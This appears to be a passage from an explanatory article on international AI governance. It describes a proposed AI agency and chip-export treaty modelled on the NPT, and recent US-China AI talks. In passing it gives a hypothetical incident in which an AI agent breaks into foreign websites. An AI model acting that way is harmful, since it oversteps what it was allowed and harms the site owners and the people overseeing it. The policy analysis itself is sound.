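The amount of material needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable. For decades, IAEA inspectors have used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for one. If bomb-makers had improved their methods threefold a year, as AI developers may have done, they would need less than 1 kilogram after two years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller thefts, just as AI regulators would have to look for ever smaller training runs.

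The right to leave would also be more dangerous in an AI treaty than in the NPT. A member can withdraw from the NPT with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A government with 32,000 H100s could begin a run of 10^26 operations as soon as its notice expired and have a new model three months later.

### An agency for AI and a treaty for chips

Belfield based his proposal on the nuclear system despite such differences. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would develop safety standards for national AI rules and check that countries met them. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar its members from exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. He modelled this ban on Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without IAEA safeguards.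 A country that failed the agency's check could start importing chips if it later passed.

The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also cover very few chips, since Belfield and his colleagues estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 are advanced AI chips. Belfield argued that countries couldn't avoid the controls for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands.

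Belfield suggested building the system in stages:

1. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity number. A registry of sales could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.
2. Auditors would make random checks on suppliers to see whether chips had gone missing.
3. Chips would include security features, which might verify their location or limit how many could work together.
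4. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system.

He expected some countries to resent the scheme, as many resent the NPT for letting only some states have a dangerous capability. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy many chips but had no effective regime for frontier AI when he wrote, so they might object to losing access. The controls would also encourage smuggling and domestic chip-making, as existing export controls do.

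China is the bigger difficulty. Belfield thought it would probably not be a member of the agency, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the export controls and American fears of spying. In that case, the agency couldn't inspect the developers closest behind the Americans. He argued that his agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by meeting the standards, which the 2024 controls did not.

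Inspections could take years to negotiate. Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections about 13 years after its founding. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear. Belfield suggested that inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering, without seeing what the chips were computing.

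He also proposed that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies. That would turn much of the frontier into a state programme, so the exemptions for military and federal activity would matter far more than they do now.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken the much more modest step of agreeing to government talks on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping made the decision in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks in September. Bessent said in May that one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

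At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The incident channel would not limit what anyone may train. Technology consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create a national reporting duty, but Congress hasn't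 passed it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

In a speech before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

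Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major operation should begin without a human. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or the separate round of dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

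Bessent's version covers how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit which models a country may build, even if both leaders accept it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a foreign observer can't easily tell whether a person or a machine chose a target.

### Two governments or many

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier developers. American companies built most of the largest known models, and the closest followers are mostly Chinese. According to the Federal Reserve, the two countries together have 88 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power. Each government already has authority over its own companies, so neither would need a new international body to impose a limit. Cheating would also be easier to notice and punish than in a treaty with 190 members, because each party would have only the other to watch.

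The 12 per cent of computing power outside the United States and China is nearly as much as China has, although Frudd reports that Trump suggested after Shenzhen that no other country was close. That computing power is spread across many countries, which would have trouble pooling it, and American companies may control some of it. But a joint pause would give those countries time to catch up and a good reason to try.

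State programmes could build on open-weight models instead of starting from scratch. Osaji cites an industry estimate that up to 80 per cent of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times, and it has a programme for sharing open-weight models and expertise with developing countries. The Swiss supercomputer would need about nine days to add a third to DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute.

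China and the United States also disagree about how to involve other countries. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI.

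To hold back other countries, the two governments would also have to limit what their own developers publish. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors would require the same limits, because anyone can download an open-weight model. China would have to give up a policy it has held since 2017, when its national AI plan made open sharing one of four basic principles.
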